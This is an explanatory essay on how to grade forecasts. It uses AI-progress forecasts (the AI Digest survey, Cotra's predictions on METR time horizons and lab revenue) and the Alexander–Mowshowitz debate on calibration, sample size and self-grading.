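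All three risk levels that could be resolved went up. The median respondent thought an increase was likely for cybersecurity and model autonomy, but gave it a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The three median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The 30% forecast accounts for most of the 0.26.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a truly new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Many respondents had argued that a model would struggle to meet the first condition, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the second. Respondents had read the threshold too narrowly or had underestimated how useful the models would be to non-experts.

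The largest error was on revenue, which came out at almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, which would have given a forecast of nearly $22 billion from the correct starting value. That accounts for about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year.

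Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with total revenue for 2025, which would be much lower, but it doubts that this mattered much. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to full-year revenue. Someone who multiplied the starting value by expected growth would also have reached the same answer under either reading.

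**Public concern.** By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. The share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's top problem rose from about 0.4% to 0.625%. A few respondents had forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention.

Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Respondents as a whole were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else, as Epoch AI points out, but they still greatly underestimated how much money the companies would make.

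### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Cotra ranked third of the 421 respondents. She submitted her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and later graded them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 had made her information out of date. Her forecast of public concern was also somewhat too high, but she was satisfied with her forecasts of the risk levels.

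Her revenue forecast was about $17 billion, little better than the median. At first she blamed having misunderstood the question as being about total revenue for the year, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting value by the growth she expected, so the misunderstanding would not have changed her answer. With the better starting value of $6.4 billion, the same growth would have given about $23 billion, still well short of the result.

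Cotra noted that she overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated how useful AI would be in practice, the reverse of the errors people usually expect from forecasters. Her third place means that she did better than most others on these questions, not that all her forecasts were close.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Their deadline is 31 December, so they cannot be given final grades yet, but by early December there was enough evidence to compare several of them with events.

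**Time horizon.** In January, the longest 50% time horizon that METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the longest one reported by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She soon thought she had been much too cautious. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. Cotra had by then joined METR, whose estimates will be used to score this forecast.

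METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were also getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's original measurements showed horizons doubling about every four months, and one doubling from 12 hours would reach Cotra's median of 24 hours. The result is therefore more likely to be above 24 hours than below, but the forecast is not yet settled.

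A miss of a few hours would mean little, because the measurements are so imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the horizons' doubling time barely changed. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

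Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion. Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). The figure is consistent with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, reported in Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026).

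If Anthropic keeps adding $10 billion a month, it will be at about $101 billion by the end of December, and OpenAI and xAI will need to add only $9 billion between them for the total to reach Cotra's median. OpenAI alone was at about $5.5 billion two years earlier, before the three companies' combined revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. Her median is therefore almost certain to be too low for a second year. Her 80th percentile is $300 billion, so the total will probably fall within her range this time.

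**Public concern.** Cotra expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the top problem in December, up from 1% a year earlier. The December survey by Gallup, a polling firm, will show whether the forecast was right.

**Tasks.** The ten tasks that Cotra judged likely or unlikely by the end of the year come in pairs, an easier and a harder one in each area:

| Area | Probably yes | Probably no |
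|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Match a top player at a complex new game, such as *Slay the Spire 2* |
| Organising events | A child's birthday party for about 20 guests | A wedding with 100 guests |
| Video | A four-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot | A film of over ten minutes that she could not easily tell from festival entries |
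| Designing games | A simple visual novel with two hours of play | A text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an admired existing one |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper from scratch that a leading journal or conference could publish |

Cotra was about 80% confident in each forecast, so she expected to get one of the five in each column wrong. She has not yet graded any of the ten, and some of the grades will depend on her own taste in films and games.

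**Automation of AI research.** Cotra gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year. Her test is whether dismissing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. No company is likely to try this, so someone will have to judge the forecast from indirect evidence.

The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, the study suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Even at that pace, the company may still depend on its researchers. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

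In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task that is itself part of AI research. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make the event to which Cotra gave a 10% chance look unlikely, but they don't rule it out, because the tests covered public models and a leading company may have stronger ones in-house.

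## How much can a graded list tell us?

### Small samples

Cotra expects to get four of her five likely tasks right, but that result would prove little. If the five tasks are unrelated and a forecaster's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, the chance that at least four happen is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 74%. For an overconfident forecaster whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time, the chance is 34%. The result is therefore only about twice as likely for the better forecaster.

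More predictions make the better forecaster easier to identify. A score of at least eight out of ten would favour the better forecaster by about four to one, and a score of exactly 40 out of 50 would do so by almost a hundred to one. Smaller errors in calibration are still hard to detect. Alexander made 61 predictions at 80% in 2016, 2020 and 2021 combined. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily get anywhere from 70% to 90% of that many right, so Alexander's 77% is as consistent with a true rate of 75% as with one of 80%.

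### Linked questions

These figures assume that each prediction is a separate test. When Mowshowitz reviewed Alexander's list for 2019, none of the personal projects had happened, while almost all the predictions about Alexander's job had come true. He thought this was more like two big predictions than many small ones. Mowshowitz's own Covid forecasts for 2021 went wrong together, because he had made them when the pandemic seemed to be winding down and had not thought through what new variants would do.

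A standard formula estimates how many unrelated questions a set of linked questions is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between a forecaster's errors on them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The 2025 AI Digest survey had eleven questions, five of them about benchmarks, and one strong model can raise several benchmark scores at once. If we assume an average correlation of 0.3 for illustration, the survey gave as much information as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 2.75 unrelated questions. At the same correlation, a hundred questions would give only as much as 3.3, so a longer list of similar questions would add little.

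Comparing people on the same questions solves part of this problem, since a surprise that affects everyone's score equally doesn't change the ranking. But someone who expects fast AI progress will give high answers to most of the questions, and a single year of fast progress can put that person near the top. Good results in several years, like Wildeford's in the ACX contests, are harder to explain this way.

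### Self-chosen questions

People who write their own questions also decide how hard the test will be. Marcus, the writers of Vox's Future Perfect section and the State of AI Report all grade their own predictions, with very different success rates:

| | Marcus | Future Perfect | State of AI Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | For 2025 | For 2025 | 2018 to 2025 |
| Number | 17 | 25 | 69 |
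| Right | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Partly right or undecided | not listed | 2 | 13 |
| Share fully right | 94% | 76% | 48% |
| Gave probabilities | No | Yes | No |

Marcus's count covers only his "high confidence" predictions. Nine of the 17 on the original list, in Marcus's *Review of past predictions*, mainly say that something will continue, such as copyright lawsuits, light regulation in the United States and the tendency of AI models to make things up. Several have no threshold. For example, someone could probably say in any year that unreliability still haunted generative AI.

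However, predicting no change can be bold when others expect a lot of it. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus predicted that it would not. Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. A bet is better evidence of boldness because someone took the other side. Marcus expects a lower success rate for 2026 because he thinks the field has become more open to new ideas.

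Walsh and Matthews (2025) explain in *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* that Future Perfect counted a prediction as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. Ten of the 19 correct predictions were about events that the writers rated below 50% and that did not happen. For example, they gave Congress a 5% chance of abolishing the Department of Education and the World Health Organization a 25% chance of declaring a bird flu pandemic.

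Because Future Perfect published probabilities, we can compare its result with what its writers should have expected, which was 16 or 17 correct out of the 23 decided predictions. They got 19, which is slightly better, but the difference could easily be luck. Their Brier score on those 23 was about 0.155.

The State of AI Report makes bolder predictions. One still open for 2027 is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading company's closed model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Being right about half the time on predictions like this could be harder than being right 94% of the time on Marcus's.

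Suppose well-informed people would have given each of Marcus's predictions a 95% chance and each of the State of AI Report's a 30% chance. They would have expected 16 of Marcus's 17 to come true, which is the number he counted, but only about 21 of the report's 69. Marcus's record would then be ordinary and the report's excellent. Different assumptions would reverse the order, and we cannot tell from the hit rates alone which assumptions are right. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, makes the same point about any claim that a forecaster gets 85% of questions right, and concludes that forecasters can only be measured against each other.

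Even one person's scores can't be compared across different sets of questions. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that its writer came 31st of 842 with a Brier score of 0.17 in a contest in the third quarter of 2023, and 17th of 1,002 with a worse score of 0.20 in the spring of 2024.

A list can also leave out the events that turn out to matter most. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16% named the event that later moved markets. At Future Perfect, Dylan Matthews correctly gave less than a 50% chance that a major AI company would claim to have built artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across the board). But his list of companies that might do so included Netflix and no Chinese firms. He had not foreseen how much attention China's DeepSeek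 would attract in January 2025, and his grade does not reflect this.

A shared list, like the ACX contest's, stops entrants from choosing questions that suit them. It can still miss an event that nobody thought to ask about.

### Self-grading and broken questions

The State of AI Report says readers should be suspicious of partial grades because its own team awards them. The success rate is 48% if all 13 partials count as misses and 67% if they all count as hits. The team publishes a reason for every verdict and never edits a prediction's original wording, so readers can at least regrade the list themselves.

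Detailed criteria leave less room for judgement in grading. Matthews gave a 30% chance that the Affordable Care Act, the main US health insurance law, would be repealed. He had decided in advance that a repeal must include at least three of five listed changes. The 2025 tax law made two of them, so he graded the repeal as not having happened. People may think his definition was too strict, but it leaves little doubt about the grade.

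Authors don't always grade in their own favour. Walsh and Matthews include a forecast by their colleague Dylan Scott, who gave a 30% chance that a gambling scandal would get an All-Star in a major American sport suspended. The baseball pitcher Emmanuel Clase was arrested and put on "nondisciplinary paid leave". Scott could have argued that this was not a suspension, but he counted it as one and marked himself wrong.

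Even an honest grader cannot always tell whether a prediction came true. Alexander's 2021 list gave a 40% chance that a new Covid variant would emerge against which no existing vaccine was more than 50% effective. He marked it true. Mowshowitz pointed out that it was false if "effective" meant preventing death, and that a booster dose raised protection against infection above 50% again. Mowshowitz would have thrown the question out. Future Perfect could not grade a prediction about new dietary guidelines because the US government delayed them until January.

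Publishing late causes a different problem. Yglesias (2026) posted his predictions for 2026 on 5 January, including one that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, which had already happened. Yglesias asked readers to trust that he had written the list before Christmas. A contest that records when each forecast arrived does not depend on this trust.

### The argument about calibration

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to Alexander's method. He considers calibration necessary but only a small part of making good predictions, because authors can choose easy questions and a well-calibrated list can contain bad forecasts.

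Alexander's 2019 list gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the race for the Democratic presidential nomination at the end of the year. If any one of them led, 25% of these predictions would come true, close to the 20% that perfect calibration requires. This would be true even if one candidate had been far more likely to lead than the others.

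Mowshowitz prefers to examine the reasoning, partly by checking whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Alexander gave a 90% chance that Donald Trump would still be president and only a 70% chance that he would be leading the race for the Republican nomination. These forecasts imply at least a 20% chance that Trump would be in office but not leading that race, even though he had no serious opponent. Alexander also gave a 70% chance that Bitcoin, then worth about $3,500, would end the year between $1,000 and $5,000. Mowshowitz thought this range was far too narrow for such a volatile asset.

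Where a market exists, he suggests a tougher test, in which the forecaster bets against the market at the market's price and then makes a second bet of the same size at the forecaster's own price. If the market's price is 50% and the forecaster's is 60%, the average price is 55%, so the forecaster profits on average only if the true probability is above 55%, which is closer to the forecaster's number than to the market's. The same condition determines whether the forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market.

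Alexander replied that most people are not trying to beat a market. They can usually accept a market price when there is one, so he finds forecasting most valuable where no price exists. His examples were whether the coronavirus would become a pandemic and whether he would be happier if he quit his job. He accepted the criticisms of calibration but said it was one of the few tests that work for such questions.

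He also doubted that anyone could judge old reasoning without being influenced by the outcome. Mowshowitz had criticised the 20% for Biden as too low, saying that the prediction markets had not rated the four candidates equally. Alexander answered that the markets had rated Biden even lower at the time, and that he had made money by betting on him. Mowshowitz accepted that he had missed this. He recommended writing down the reasons for a forecast along with it, so that they are harder to misremember.

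### Does practice improve forecasts?

On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record and judge predictions, the 615 people who made a single prediction had an average Brier score of 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The 76 people who made more than 100 predictions averaged 0.153. People who forecast well may be more likely to continue, which could explain the difference.

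A better test is to follow the same people over time. Those with more than 100 predictions scored 0.153 on their first 50 and 0.156 on their last 50, so their scores did not improve. But the later questions seem to have been harder, since the average score of everyone who answered the same questions worsened from 0.147 to 0.156. The frequent forecasters therefore went from slightly worse than average to average, which is weak evidence of learning. They also had little feedback to learn from, because many of their early predictions had not resolved when they made the later ones. The Metaculus data from the same analysis contain only the site's combined forecasts, so they can't show whether individuals improve.

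Beginners could gain more by moving their forecasts towards 50%. Among people with fewer than five predictions, events given an 80% to 90% chance happened only 50% to 60% of the time. Moving the one-time users' forecasts about halfway towards 50% would have improved their average score from 0.245 to 0.220.

### From one year to many

Accurate predictions about one year are weak support for someone's longer forecasts. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Their scores therefore give no reason to prefer either group's view of the following decade.

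On Metaculus, where many of the same questions appear at several distances, the combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.151 less than a year ahead and about 0.17 further out (lower is better). PredictionBook forecasts showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.162 less than a year ahead and 0.140 more than five years ahead, but the long-range questions there were different and may have been easier. On both sites, people overestimated how often things would happen, and the bias grew with distance.

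Grading one year of a detailed prediction can tell us something about its later years. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a rapid rise to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's creators, compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the rise would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

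This conclusion assumes that the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to reduce the pace, not counting AI's own contribution to research. The averaging method also matters, since averaging the original data over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%.

### From technology to politics

Skill in one subject may not carry over to another either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by predicting technical progress, often by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs. Politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and forecasters can't extend a line to predict how the public will react to an accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

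Nardo's main example is an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks and that AI would shift people's political views, but neither happened as he expected. Nardo considers the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* roughly on track too, but its prediction that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026 has not come true, and the companies still compete with each other.

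These examples come from one forecaster and one project he worked on, so they are a small sample of linked predictions. The State of AI Report's results by subject give mixed support. In an analysis of its predictions up to 2024, it scored 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics, but 67% on policy, with half credit for partials. It made only four predictions about geopolitics and six about policy. Wildeford did well both in the AI Digest survey and in contests that were mostly about other subjects, which suggests that skill can sometimes carry over.

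Large groups seem to be fairly well calibrated across subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. This calibration does not refute Nardo, because a group can stay calibrated on politics by being less confident.

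### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. Two bots finished in the top eleven of the 2025 ACX contest. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

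These systems usually combine an ordinary frontier model with a program that guides it through a long research process. Alexander tried one from the company FutureSearch, asking for the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the event happens, and even then a single outcome will hardly test a 7% forecast.

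Anyone who only wants a good probability for a public event therefore needs a human's list less. But Alexander used his lists to test his own sense of certainty, often on private matters, and he can't learn from an AI forecast how often his own 80% predictions come true. Readers who rely on a commentator's judgement about AI also need forecasts that the commentator made without copying a bot's.
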